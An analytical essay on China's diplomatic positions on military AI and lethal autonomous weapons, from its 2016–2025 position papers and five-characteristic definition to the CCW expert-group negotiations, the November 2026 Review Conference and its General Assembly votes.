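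China submitted the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) to a meeting of the CCW parties on 16 November 2022, as Wang (2022) reported in *Paper calls for ethical governance of artificial intelligence*. The paper is more practical than its predecessor in one respect, because China replaced "countries" with "governments" and asked them to make AI developers do things such as review the ethics of data collection and avoid the premature use of dangerous technologies. A government could turn these requirements into law, and outsiders could read the law. But the paper is about AI in general, and China asked governments to build ethical systems suited to their own "national conditions". China said the proposals were based partly on its own policies and practices, but did not promise to maintain any of those policies or practices.

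Xi Jinping, a more authoritative speaker, announced the 2023 Initiative that October at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit on China's overseas infrastructure programme, and China (2023) sent it to the UN Secretary-General a few days later. Xi had the authority to bind China in law, but the text he announced was too vague to do so. *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), as the Foreign Ministry published it, asks for less on military AI than China had in 2021. Its only sentence on the subject calls for all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible.

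A month later a reporter asked China's defence ministry about a possible agreement with the United States to limit military AI. Its spokesman, Wu Qian, said that China was willing to work with others towards a consensus and to ensure that relevant weapon systems always remained under human control, according to the ministry's transcript, *国防部:共同规范发展人工智能军事应用* (2023). The statement is significant because the defence ministry, and not only China's diplomats, used this language. But Wu offered to seek an agreement and did not say what the PLA would do without one.

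In 2024 the UN General Assembly invited states to give their views on military AI, and China replied the following April with *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025). It introduced its points with "we would like to suggest". Unlike the 2021 paper, it called for respect for human dignity and human rights, and for a system for testing AI according to its risk, which the 2023 Initiative had already proposed for AI in general. It left out the 2021 paper's call for self-restraint in research. China also asked all countries to improve their domestic laws on AI, again according to their national conditions. The Secretary-General's report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025), summarised the replies "without prejudice" to any state's position, so no government took on a commitment by contributing.

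The white paper of November 2025 says that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race with other countries". This is the only sentence in these general documents that reads like a promise about China's own conduct. It binds China alone and does not depend on any other country's consent. But it does not commit China to a definite act, because the white paper does not say what would count as an arms race. The rest of the sentence makes this harder to settle, because it says China will develop military AI in line with global military trends and the needs of its national defence. Arms races usually grow as each side responds to the other, and following global trends would give China a reason to build more autonomous weapons if the United States did.

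Mokry found a similar claim, that China never joins arms races, in all three of China's arms control white papers, from 1995, 2005 and 2025. The 2025 nuclear promise is more specific than the one on AI, since it rules out a race in spending, numbers or scale. Yet Mokry describes China's nuclear arsenal as rapidly expanding. China evidently sees no contradiction, so it may not regard a rapid build-up of AI weapons as breaking the AI promise either.

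The white paper's commitment on the arms trade is more specific than anything in its section on military AI. On the arms trade, China "undertakes not to sell weapons to entities with no governmental authorization". That sentence names an act and a class of buyers, and a captured weapon or a shipping record could expose a breach. On military AI, China "takes necessary measures" against proliferation and "highlights the necessity" of a quality control system, but the paper doesn't say what the measures are or whether the system exists.

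Analysts disagree less about the white paper than about the 2021 position paper. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang sees China moving towards a more active role in arms control. Mokry agrees that China wants to shape the rules, but expects it to avoid limits on its own behaviour while it modernises its forces. The wording on AI fits Mokry's expectation.

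China has since used its position to criticise the United States. In March 2026 a reporter asked China's Ministry of National Defense about American forces' use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. The ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, warned against letting algorithms decide who lives and dies, in a statement the ministry titled *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld*. If the PLA let algorithms make those decisions, other governments could hold it to the standard China publicly applied to the United States, even though China never promised to meet it.

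Three months later Shen Jian, Li's successor as disarmament ambassador, restated the position at the UN. According to Fudan University's summary, *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026), he called military AI an irreversible trend and urged the international community to be prudent and responsible. He said all relevant weapon systems "should" remain under human control, but still did not say which systems are relevant.

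## Which autonomous weapons would China ban, and would it stop building them?

China's general papers on military AI call for human control of "relevant" weapons without saying which weapons those are. China has been more precise in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, where it has called for a treaty, described the weapons that the treaty should prohibit and named an existing protocol as the model. But its description fits very few weapons, and the protocol bans the use of certain weapons without banning their development or production.

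### Three papers and a statement

In December 2016, China told the CCW parties that it supported a legally binding protocol on "issues related to the use of LAWS", similar to the CCW's protocol on blinding laser weapons. *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) points out that other major arms producers did not support a ban. China wanted states to agree on a definition first. It asked for a strict account of the human role and rejected "meaningful human control", the standard many campaigners prefer, as too vague.

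China asked states to be cautious about using such weapons until they found a solution, and above all not to use them indiscriminately against civilians, which international law already forbade. It did not ask anyone to stop developing them. It even said they could be useful on missions where nuclear, biological or chemical weapons would endanger soldiers.

A few days before 84 states met in Geneva for a week of talks in April 2018, China submitted a position paper that defined lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) by five features. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, notes that China left its earlier support for a protocol out of this paper. China asked states to consider how general legal norms apply to these weapons, and warned against any "prejudged outcome" that might impede the development of AI.

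On 13 April, the last day of the meeting, the Chinese delegation said that it wanted to negotiate and conclude a new protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The same day, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, welcomed China as one of 26 countries calling for a ban. But when the campaigners asked what the ban would cover, the delegation confirmed that it meant use only. *Report on Activities* (Wareham 2018), the campaign's account of the meeting, records that China did not support a ban on development or production. The campaign marks China's name with an asterisk in its list of supporters.

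The campaign's records are the main evidence for this limit. They are credible because the campaign wanted as many governments on its list as possible, so it had no reason to understate China's support.

China combined the treaty and the definition in August 2022, in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). It proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. It repeated the five features from 2018 almost word for word, but now used them to define the unacceptable weapons. A weapon that lacked one of the features, which in 2018 would not have been a LAWS at all, could now count as an autonomous weapon and come under some regulation.

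### The five characteristics

China listed these characteristics of unacceptable weapons:

1. **Lethality:** the weapon has a "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means".
2. **Autonomy:** there is an "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task".
3. **Impossibility for termination:** "once started, there is no way to terminate the operation".
4. **Indiscriminate killing:** the weapon kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
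5. **Evolution:** by interacting with its environment, the weapon can learn autonomously and expand its functions and capabilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations".

China wrote that weapons with "all of the five characteristics" carry significant humanitarian risks, and that the international community could consider a legal instrument to prohibit them.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics before the ban applies, its maker can avoid the ban by removing any one. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations if each characteristic is either present or absent, and the ban covers only one. A ban on every weapon that is both lethal and autonomous in China's sense would cover 2³ = 8, because the other three characteristics would no longer matter. Adding a condition can only shrink a ban or leave it unchanged. These figures do not measure how many weapons each ban would cover, because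 real weapons are not spread evenly across the 32 combinations.

The third characteristic is probably the easiest to remove. A weapon with a radio receiver and a working stop command falls outside the prohibited class, even if it still chooses its own targets and its crew never sends the command. Kania made the same point about the 2018 definition, which would not cover a system with a failsafe for malfunctions. Freezing the software before launch, so that the weapon cannot learn in the field, would remove the fifth.

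Under the fourth criterion, a weapon must kill regardless of its target to fall in China's prohibited class, so a ban on using such weapons would only stop the PLA from doing what humanitarian law already forbids. Few armies would want such a weapon anyway, since it would be as dangerous to their own soldiers as to the enemy.

### Six weapons put through the test

China's definition of an acceptable weapon is also demanding. Such a weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must always be under human control, people must be able to suspend it at any time, and it must comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

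The table applies both definitions to six simplified designs. *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* (Al Qubaisi, 2025) describes defensive systems as the most common autonomous weapons so far, and counts mines among those that work independently once someone has set them. The anti-radiation drone circles until it detects a radar signal, then dives onto the source.

| Weapon | Lethal? | No human intervention? | No way to stop it? | Kills regardless of target? | Evolves beyond expectations? | All five? | Acceptable? |
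|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition with an operator and a working recall command | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Probably |
| Anti-radiation drone with no recall link | Yes | Yes, after launch | Yes | No, it seeks radars | No | No | No, nobody can suspend it |
| Naval mine with no remote switch | Yes | Yes, once armed | Yes | Arguably, if any ship can trigger it | No | No | No, nobody can suspend it |
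| Ship's defensive gun in automatic mode, with a crew watching | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Probably |
| Drone swarm that has lost its radio link | Yes | Yes, from then on | Yes, until the link returns | No, if it keeps to its target profile | No, if its software is fixed | No | Not while the link is down |
| Imaginary swarm that learns in the field, has no stop command and attacks anyone it meets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

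All six weapons are lethal. The autonomy condition removes the loitering munition and the defensive gun, because people supervise them. The termination condition removes the swarm without a link only if a stop command counts even when the swarm cannot receive it. Otherwise, it removes nothing more. The requirement that the weapon kill indiscriminately removes the anti-radiation drone, the swarm without a link and perhaps the mine. The requirement that it also evolve leaves only the imaginary swarm.

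The last two conditions therefore matter most for existing weapons. A ban based on only the first three would cover some mines and anti-radiation drones, which armies have had for decades.

China's proposed ban would not cover the anti-radiation drone, because the drone attacks only radars and so does not kill regardless of its target. But a radar can stand beside a block of flats or guide civilian aircraft, and nobody can call the drone back after launch. Humanitarian law already requires the commander to rule out such strikes beforehand, and the ban would add no protection to that duty.

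The swarm without a link raises a drafting problem, because "no way to terminate" could describe a weapon's design or its state at a given moment. If it describes the weapon's state, an enemy could make a permitted weapon prohibited by jamming its radio in mid-flight, and governments would probably reject such a rule. But if only the design counts, a stop command that works on a test range without jamming is enough, even if any competent enemy could block it.

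The autonomy condition has a similar gap, because China did not say when a "task" begins. An officer who programs a weapon's search area has intervened in the task if the task includes planning, but not if it starts at launch. If planning counts, almost no weapon operates without human intervention during the "entire process".

The evolution condition depends on whose expectations count. A developer who expected a weapon to find new tactics could say it had not exceeded expectations, even if those tactics surprised its crew. A participant in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, an online forum discussion, asked how the condition would apply to AI agents that keep an external memory or learn a task from a few examples. Such an agent can change its behaviour while its underlying model stays the same. China recognised part of the difficulty and encouraged states to develop more specific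 criteria for autonomy and evolution.

### "Include but not limited to"

China wrote that the characteristics of unacceptable weapons "should include but not limited to" the five. This could mean that an unacceptable weapon must have all five and possibly others, in which case negotiators could add a sixth condition and make the banned class even smaller. Or it could mean that the list of objectionable features is open, which would make the class larger because a weapon might be unacceptable for some other reason, such as picking out people by ethnicity.

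The sentence about "all of the five" doesn't resolve this. China wrote that states could prohibit weapons with all five characteristics, but it did not say outright that they should prohibit only those.

China's two categories also leave some weapons unclassified. The anti-radiation drone, the mine and the swarm without a link fail the test for an acceptable weapon but lack at least one of the five characteristics of an unacceptable one. If failing the first test is enough to make a weapon unacceptable, China has proposed a broad ban that would cover weapons already in service. But the requirement that people be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time has no effect if every weapon lacking one of the five characteristics is acceptable.

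Most analysts adopt the narrow reading. Mako, in his Lieber Institute article, treats the five characteristics as cumulative and finds that China kept this threshold through the 2025 sessions of the GGE. Bode and colleagues call the threshold "extremely high" and note that other states that favour a ban prefer to identify the weapons by their autonomy and the degree of human control. China has done little to encourage a broader reading, and in its November 2025 working paper for the CCW parties it mentioned neither the five characteristics nor a ban.

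The PLA has used a much wider definition. Its 2011 dictionary of military terms, which Kania cites, defines an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The two definitions do not contradict each other, because the dictionary definition was not a proposal for what a treaty should prohibit. But the PLA could describe many weapons as AI weapons without calling them unacceptable.

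Chinese diplomats do not think their definition is narrow. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, interviewed delegates who thought that weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. That is a reason to act early, but it does not broaden the definition. A weapon without human oversight has only one of the five characteristics for certain, and to fall under the ban it would also have to be lethal, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve.

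### Who decides what is acceptable?

The requirement that people can suspend an acceptable weapon "at any time" is stronger than the same clause in the 2021 position paper from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which was weakened by the word "efforts". If China had promised to field only weapons that people can stop, that would have come close to a concrete obligation.

In the 2022 paper, however, China said that countries should choose their own measures and ways of carrying them out "based on their own national situation". It repeated its 2021 calls for training and tiered regulation, and suggested that governments exchange experience through case studies and workshops. It did not propose that any outside body inspect weapons, or that governments tell others how they had classified them.

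Suppose a navy has a gun that gives its crew two seconds to cancel an attack. One government might decide two seconds is too short for real human control, while another might classify the gun as acceptable because the cancel button works. Under China's proposal, each could follow its own judgement without having to defend it to the other.

Military planners often distinguish between a person "in the loop", who approves each attack, and a person "on the loop", who watches the weapon and can step in. Mako finds China's approach closer to the second. He also thinks this arrangement makes it harder to establish who is responsible for an unlawful attack when the weapon carried out most of it under human supervision that its government considered "appropriate".

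China also asked the GGE to distinguish offensive from defensive autonomous weapons, and weapons aimed at equipment from those aimed at people. These distinctions could support more detailed rules, such as a treaty that allows a gun that shoots down missiles but restricts a drone that targets soldiers. But China did not say which of these weapons deserved stricter treatment, and neither distinction appears in the five characteristics.

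### What a ban on use leaves open

The ban that China's delegation described in April 2018 covered only the use of prohibited weapons. A state could still research and test such a weapon, produce it in quantity, issue it to its forces and sell it abroad.

Other treaties ban more than a weapon's use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons, but armies could still produce and store them. Later treaties banned production and storage too, as *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a guide from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining, explains. China belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, so it does not object in principle to a ban on developing and producing a weapon. But it has not joined the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines, which also covers everything from development to use.

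| Agreement or proposal | Use | Transfer | Development and production | Stockpiling | Does it bind China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol on chemical and biological weapons, 1925 | Banned | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned | Yes |
| Protocol on blinding laser weapons, 1995 | Banned | Banned | Not covered | Not covered | Yes |
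| Anti-personnel mine treaty, 1997 | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned | No |
| China's proposal on autonomous weapons, April 2018 | Would be banned | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | No, it is a proposal |

The difference between banning use and banning production matters most in a crisis. If a rival has thousands of autonomous weapons, a government cannot count on a promise not to use them. It therefore has a reason to build its own, and the rival can then cite those as a reason to build more. A ban on production gives each side more warning, because a government that wants to break it has to build the weapons before it can use them.

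However, a production ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify. A loitering munition that waits for human approval can look the same as one that doesn't. An army could build the permitted version, keep software that doesn't wait for approval in reserve and install it when war began. Inspectors would need to see code that governments treat as secret, and even if they found no violation, the army could change the software later. One advantage of banning only use is that states don't have to make a promise that nobody could check in peacetime.

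But a ban on use would be hard to verify too, because wreckage may not show whether an operator approved the strike. An army accused of using a weapon that lacked a stop command could also say that the weapon had one but the army had not needed to use it.

The 2022 paper is less clear about development than the 2018 statement. China wrote that states could work towards an instrument to "prohibit such weapons systems", without limiting the prohibition to their use, so the wording alone could cover production. But in the same sentence China named the blinding-laser protocol as the example to follow, and that protocol does not cover production. An instrument that followed the protocol closely would at least ban transfer, which China's 2018 statement did not propose.

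China does not promise in any of the three papers to stop building autonomous weapons. The 2022 paper repeats the 2021 call for "self-restraint" in research and development, but only in the passage on acceptable weapons.

Bode and colleagues go further when they describe the 2021 position paper as support for a global agreement not to develop fully autonomous weapons that people cannot suspend. China proposed no such agreement in the paper. Bode and colleagues also found no publicly available Chinese law or other measure that bans developing autonomous weapons.

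### The protocol that China chose as its model

The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) bans states from using or transferring laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary corrective lenses. States negotiated it before such weapons had become common, which makes it an obvious precedent for people who want to ban autonomous weapons early.

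Negotiators had considered a wider ban. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck 1996), a history by an ICRC lawyer, reproduces a draft from the preparatory talks. One article would have forbidden states to "[produce and] employ" lasers primarily designed to blind. The brackets mark words that negotiators had not agreed on. The final protocol does not ban production, and many governments said they would have liked stricter rules.

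At the time, China had a blinding laser on the market. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) reported that the Chinese arms company Norinco showed its "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines in spring 1995. According to the sales leaflet, which Doswald-Beck quotes, one of its major applications was to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. The National Interest's *China's Laser Guns* identifies the weapon as the ZM-87 and adds that Norinco also exhibited it in the United Arab Emirates.

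The CCW parties adopted the protocol that October, and China consented to it on 4 November 1998, according to VERA Files, a Philippine news organisation. Under the protocol, Norinco could not export any laser that met the protocol's definition and the PLA could not use one, but Norinco could still make more and the PLA could keep those it had.

Even the export ban depended on how China described the laser. According to the leaflet, the weapon was especially useful against soldiers aiming through optical instruments and could also damage electronic sensors. The protocol covers weapons designed to blind unenhanced eyes, so a government could argue that it didn't cover a laser meant for people looking through gunsights. The leaflet's broader claim about injuring enemy soldiers would have made that argument harder for China. A similar dispute could arise over the stop command on an autonomous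 weapon, because in both cases whether the ban applies depends partly on how the maker describes the design.

The United States was in a similar position. It had been the only state to oppose a protocol outright at the last preparatory meeting, and it had developed a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people a kilometre away. On 31 August 1995, weeks before the final negotiations, it approved a contract for fifty prototypes. The next day, the Pentagon announced that it prohibited the use of lasers designed to cause permanent blindness and would support negotiations against their use. Both countries could accept the protocol without agreeing to end their research on these weapons.

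In December 2015, *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, reported that the country was updating several "home-made blinding laser weapons". A laser safety website wrote in *China: Military is equipped with blinding laser weapons* that China's use of them appeared to violate the protocol. But the protocol forbids using such weapons against an enemy, not issuing them to troops. The weapons may also fall outside its definition, since Popular Science's *Chinese Soldiers Have Laser Guns* describes them as ostensibly meant for use against the optics of drones and armoured vehicles. The report is therefore not evidence of a breach, but it does show that a country can keep developing lasers of this general kind for twenty years after the ban without clearly breaking it.

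The model also fits autonomous weapons less well because autonomy is often just a setting. A drone can wait for an operator's approval in one mode and attack without it in another, so a soldier could move it into or out of a prohibited class in seconds. A laser built to blind people, by contrast, is a separate device, and an army can do without it while keeping its laser rangefinders.

### Why China wants a narrow ban

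China gives two main reasons in the 2022 paper. The first is that the technology behind autonomous weapons also has civilian uses, so a broad discussion would produce more disagreement and make any result harder to reach. The second is that general prohibitions could undermine countries' legitimate defence and their right to use the technology peacefully. China adds that a weapon with autonomy in some parts of an operation, such as observation, does not necessarily have indiscriminate effects.

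These are good reasons not to ban research on image recognition or self-flying aircraft, but weaker reasons to let states produce finished weapons that China itself calls unacceptable. The Chemical Weapons Convention faced the same difficulty, because factories also use many of the relevant chemicals to make medicines, plastics and pesticides. It bans toxic chemicals according to purpose, so a company can make a chemical for industry but not for a weapon. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise allow the software but forbid states to build it into a weapon with all five characteristics. Compliance would be harder to verify than with chemicals, because software is easier to copy and hide, but that problem is separate from dual use.

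Kania sees China's position as strategic ambiguity that lets it side with countries that want a ban, put pressure on the United States and other democracies whose voters may dislike "killer robots", and still develop its own weapons. She connects this to the PLA's idea of legal warfare, which treats law partly as a means of restricting an adversary. She notes that on the day China announced its support for a ban, its air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

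The two announcements do not contradict each other, despite their striking timing. A country can seek to ban only the use of a weapon and still hold a contest to develop it, and the contest's drones would probably have lacked several of the five characteristics anyway. China's position is ambiguous mainly about which weapons it would ban, since its delegation gave the campaigners a plain answer about development.

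Kania also doubted that the PLA would want weapons beyond its control. Its command culture is highly centralised, and leaders reluctant to give junior officers much freedom are unlikely to give more to a machine. If she is right, China's support for a ban on uncontrollable weapons may be sincere, but the PLA would give up very little under such a ban.

Bode and colleagues give more weight to fear of the United States. Many Chinese analysts saw the Americans as leaders in military robotics, and a ban could help restrain a stronger rival. This explains why China would want a treaty, but it explains the narrow definition less well, since American engineers could avoid the ban by adding a stop command as easily as Chinese engineers could.

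A narrow ban could still be worth having. States find it easier to give up a weapon before their armies depend on it, and the blinding-laser protocol came when two companies were only beginning to produce such weapons for sale. Once enough states had ratified the protocol to bring it into force, the Red Cross said in a statement published by the Acronym Institute (1998) that the ban on transfer might also keep the lasers away from terrorists and criminals. Similarly, if armies never sell a self-learning weapon that nobody can stop, fewer people will be able to misuse it.

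A first agreement can also lead to a wider one. The 1925 ban on using chemical weapons established that armies should not fight with gas, and governments later built on it when they banned production. A treaty based on China's five characteristics would commit its members to the principle that some weapons are too autonomous to use. Later negotiators could then widen the ban by dropping one or two of the characteristics, without arguing for the principle again.

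The history of chemical weapons also supports the opposite view, because 68 years passed between the ban on use and the convention that banned production, and several countries built enormous stockpiles in between. AI is developing much faster than chemistry did. Kania's other objection is that banning an extreme class of weapons can make all other weapons look legitimate. A government accused of letting drones choose human targets could reply that states had agreed on what was unacceptable, and that its drones were allowed because they had a stop command.

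How useful China's ban would be therefore depends on the rules for weapons outside it. A treaty could combine a small prohibited class with binding limits on the rest, such as where and for how long an autonomous weapon may operate. China has proposed the prohibited class but would let each country set its own limits for the others, which include nearly every autonomous weapon an army is likely to build.

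## How has China acted when rules on autonomous weapons were being drafted?

In November 2019 the CCW parties adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons by consensus, so China could have blocked them but did not. Unlike its position papers, the principles are text that China agreed with other states.

### The eleven guiding principles

The first principle is that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons. Under the others, people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and autonomous weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command. New weapons must undergo legal review. Governments should consider hacking, theft by terrorists and proliferation, and should assess risks during design and testing. A few principles concern the talks themselves. Delegates should not describe the technology as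 if it were human or obstruct its civilian uses, and the CCW is an appropriate place to deal with the subject.

The principles are not a protocol, and no state signed or ratified them, so they have no treaty force. But they are a political commitment, because China accepted them along with the other parties. If a Chinese drone killed civilians and Beijing blamed the software, other governments could reply that China agreed in 2019 that people remain responsible.

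The principles add little to China's existing obligations. The one on new weapons repeats Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. The one on "human-machine interaction" allows that interaction to take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, so an army that approves every shot and an army that only sets a search area could both claim to comply. None of the eleven principles imposes a concrete obligation or gives outsiders a way to check compliance.

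### The rolling text

In 2023 the CCW parties gave the GGE a harder mandate, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots. The phrase "without prejudging its nature" let delegates draft text without first deciding whether it would go into a treaty, a declaration or a handbook.

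In 2024, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, compiled a draft from states' proposals. He repeatedly collected objections and issued new versions until September 2026. Diplomats call such a draft a rolling text. The group spent thirty days on it in formal meetings, ten a year, and the chair held many informal consultations in between, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a later meeting.

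China said little in the formal sessions. Automated Decision Research counted 26 countries that spoke five times or more at the March 2026 session. Russia spoke most often, and the 26 included Panama, Norway and Singapore, but not China. By the morning of the last day of the final session, only Russia, the United States and South Korea had spoken ten times or more. These counts leave out private consultations, where a delegation can do a great deal. Gerald Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute in March 2026, also found no new Chinese working papers and no change in what Chinese delegates were saying.

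The public accounts show where China stood on most of the disputed points, but not which sentences of the rolling text, if any, it asked the chair to change.

Drafts from 2024 and 2025 defined an autonomous weapon roughly as one that can identify or select a target and attack it without a person intervening in those tasks. That definition is far wider than China's class of unacceptable weapons. The two are compatible, because a treaty with two tiers needs a broad definition of everything it covers and a narrower one of what it bans. An anti-radiation drone, for example, would meet the drafts' definition but fall outside the class China would ban.

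The word "lethal" has a similar effect. The ICRC and most campaigners leave it out and refer to autonomous weapon systems, because a weapon that wrecks a water plant can do great harm without being built to kill anyone. China made a "sufficient lethal payload" the first of its five characteristics. The word stayed in the name of the talks and in the text the group finally adopted. The accounts of the drafting do not record whether China argued for keeping it.

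The argument about human control was about which adjective should describe it. At the September 2025 session, delegates debated the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) discusses. The United States prefers "judgment" and many other states prefer "control", so the draft used both. Chinese delegates said repeatedly that weapons must always stay under human control. Mako calls this a demand for "meaningful human control", although China rejected that phrase in 2016 as too vague. He also notes that China asks only for "appropriate" human involvement in weapons outside the banned class. "Context-appropriate" would suit that position because it lets the amount of control vary with the circumstances, which each army would be the first to judge for itself.

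China has favoured two tiers since 2022, so the structure of the rolling text should have been acceptable to it. The disagreement is over where to draw the line between the tiers. In September 2025 a large group of states called for negotiations based on the text. According to Mako, they wanted to prohibit systems that lack context-appropriate human control. China's own ban would cover few of those systems, so China and these states could all vote for "prohibitions and regulations" while meaning very different things by "prohibitions".

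### Support for a treaty "when the conditions are mature"

China made its clearest recent statement on legal form in October 2025, in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Its delegation supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature" and said states should first seek consensus on "working characterisations" of the weapons and on the scope of regulation (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*, 2025). According to Mako, China had used almost the same wording in 2024.

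There is a sensible argument for agreeing on a definition first, since negotiators who cannot agree what they are regulating may spend years on a treaty that each government reads differently. But if negotiations must wait for a definition adopted by consensus, any CCW party, including China, can hold them up by blocking the definition.

Less than a year later the GGE met much of it. The group's final session began on 31 August 2026, and it adopted its report by consensus early on 5 September. In den Bosch told the CCW parties the next week that the agreed elements included a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons, prohibitions and regulations connected with humanitarian law, a requirement for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on accountability. That gave China its agreed characterisation and at least part of an agreed scope.

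The text had become weaker during the negotiations. Austria told the same meeting that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Løvold blames the United States and Russia. China welcomed the report. The group recommended the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so the parties, including China, could still revisit everything in it.

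China had an early opportunity to say whether the conditions were now mature when the CCW parties met for three days, the week after the GGE finished, to prepare for the Seventh Review Conference in November. Delegations said what mandate they wanted the conference to adopt. The table draws on the United Nations transcript of the session on autonomous weapons and the United Nations transcript (2026) of the opening day. Software produced both transcripts, so the wording may be slightly off.

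| State | What it wanted from the Review Conference | Did it ask for treaty negotiations? |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | A mandate to negotiate a protocol on the basis of the agreed elements | Yes |
| New Zealand | A move from deliberation towards negotiating binding rules | Yes |
| Sri Lanka | An explicit mandate to negotiate a binding instrument | Yes |
| France | Endorsement of the report and a mandate to "discuss" a future instrument | No |
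| United Kingdom | A new mandate that builds on the report and commands broad support | Did not say |
| United States | A new mandate that builds on the report | Did not say |
| China | A "mutually acceptable mandate" that builds on the report | Did not say |
| Russia | A mandate acceptable to all, with the GGE remaining a forum for discussions | No |

In its statement, China expected the conference to reach a mandate "through consensus-based negotiations". This referred to negotiating the mandate itself. China did not say what the mandate should be, so the statement was not a call to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons.

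China went further than Russia in one respect. On the opening day, it said that it favoured new rules for new and emerging technologies, while Russia saw no convincing argument for any further restriction on autonomous weapons. But China's formula of a "mutually acceptable" mandate left the outcome to the least willing state. The mandate would need the agreement of Russia, which had just said that it wanted more discussion.

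If China had been keen to negotiate, it would probably have mentioned that its main precondition had just been met. Austria was far less happy with the text the group had agreed, but argued that it was good enough to start from and that another round of deliberation would settle nothing. China could reasonably reply that the scope of regulation was still open, since many delegations thought the agreed elements too thin and the group had deliberately left their legal nature undecided.

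A month later Sun Xiaobo, head of the arms control department at China's Foreign Ministry, set out four principles for military AI at the First Committee: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. He also supported a UN role in building governance frameworks. China Daily's report of the speech, *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026), mentions no position on the mandate that the CCW parties would have to settle five weeks later.

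### The Review Conference of November 2026

Russia blocked the agenda as soon as the conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed launching negotiations, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold reports that a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and that a dozen states wanted it within a year. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in support of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

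The delegates then spent two days behind closed doors weakening the proposal. By Thursday evening its main verbs and nouns were all in square brackets, which meant that someone objected to them. The draft listed "consider and formulate" beside "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" beside "protocol". On Friday someone suggested a "framework protocol", which puzzled delegates because the CCW is already a framework to which states attach protocols. The wording was changed to a plain protocol, then to an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

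At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions. By half past three the draft contained neither, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. They left the question of whether it will be binding to a later meeting.

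Neither Løvold nor the Associated Press reports what China said in that room. The public record does not show whether it backed the word "negotiate", opposed it or kept quiet. China must have accepted the final wording, since a single objection would have blocked it.

Løvold describes the majority making repeated concessions to bring Russia and the United States on board. If China had been refusing too, the majority would have needed to win it over as well, and someone would probably have noticed. This suggests that China could have accepted a stronger text. But Russia's refusal was enough on its own to block one, so a second government with doubts had no reason to voice them at three in the morning and share the blame. China's absence from the list of blockers is therefore not evidence that it wanted a treaty.

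We can say with more confidence that China did not lead. It had called for a binding protocol in 2016, before most of the seven sponsors had begun their campaign in this form, but it was not one of the sponsors when the parties had a draft mandate to consider.

### How China has voted in New York

Governments' positions are clearer in General Assembly votes than in consensus talks, because each government's vote is recorded. All UN members can vote on a draft twice, in the First Committee in the autumn and in the full Assembly some weeks later. The resolutions are recommendations, so even a vote in favour would not have bound China.

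| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Abstained |
| General Assembly, December 2023 (resolution 78/241) | 152 | 4 | 11 | Abstained |
| General Assembly, 2 December 2024 (resolution 79/62) | 166 | 3 | 15 | Abstained |
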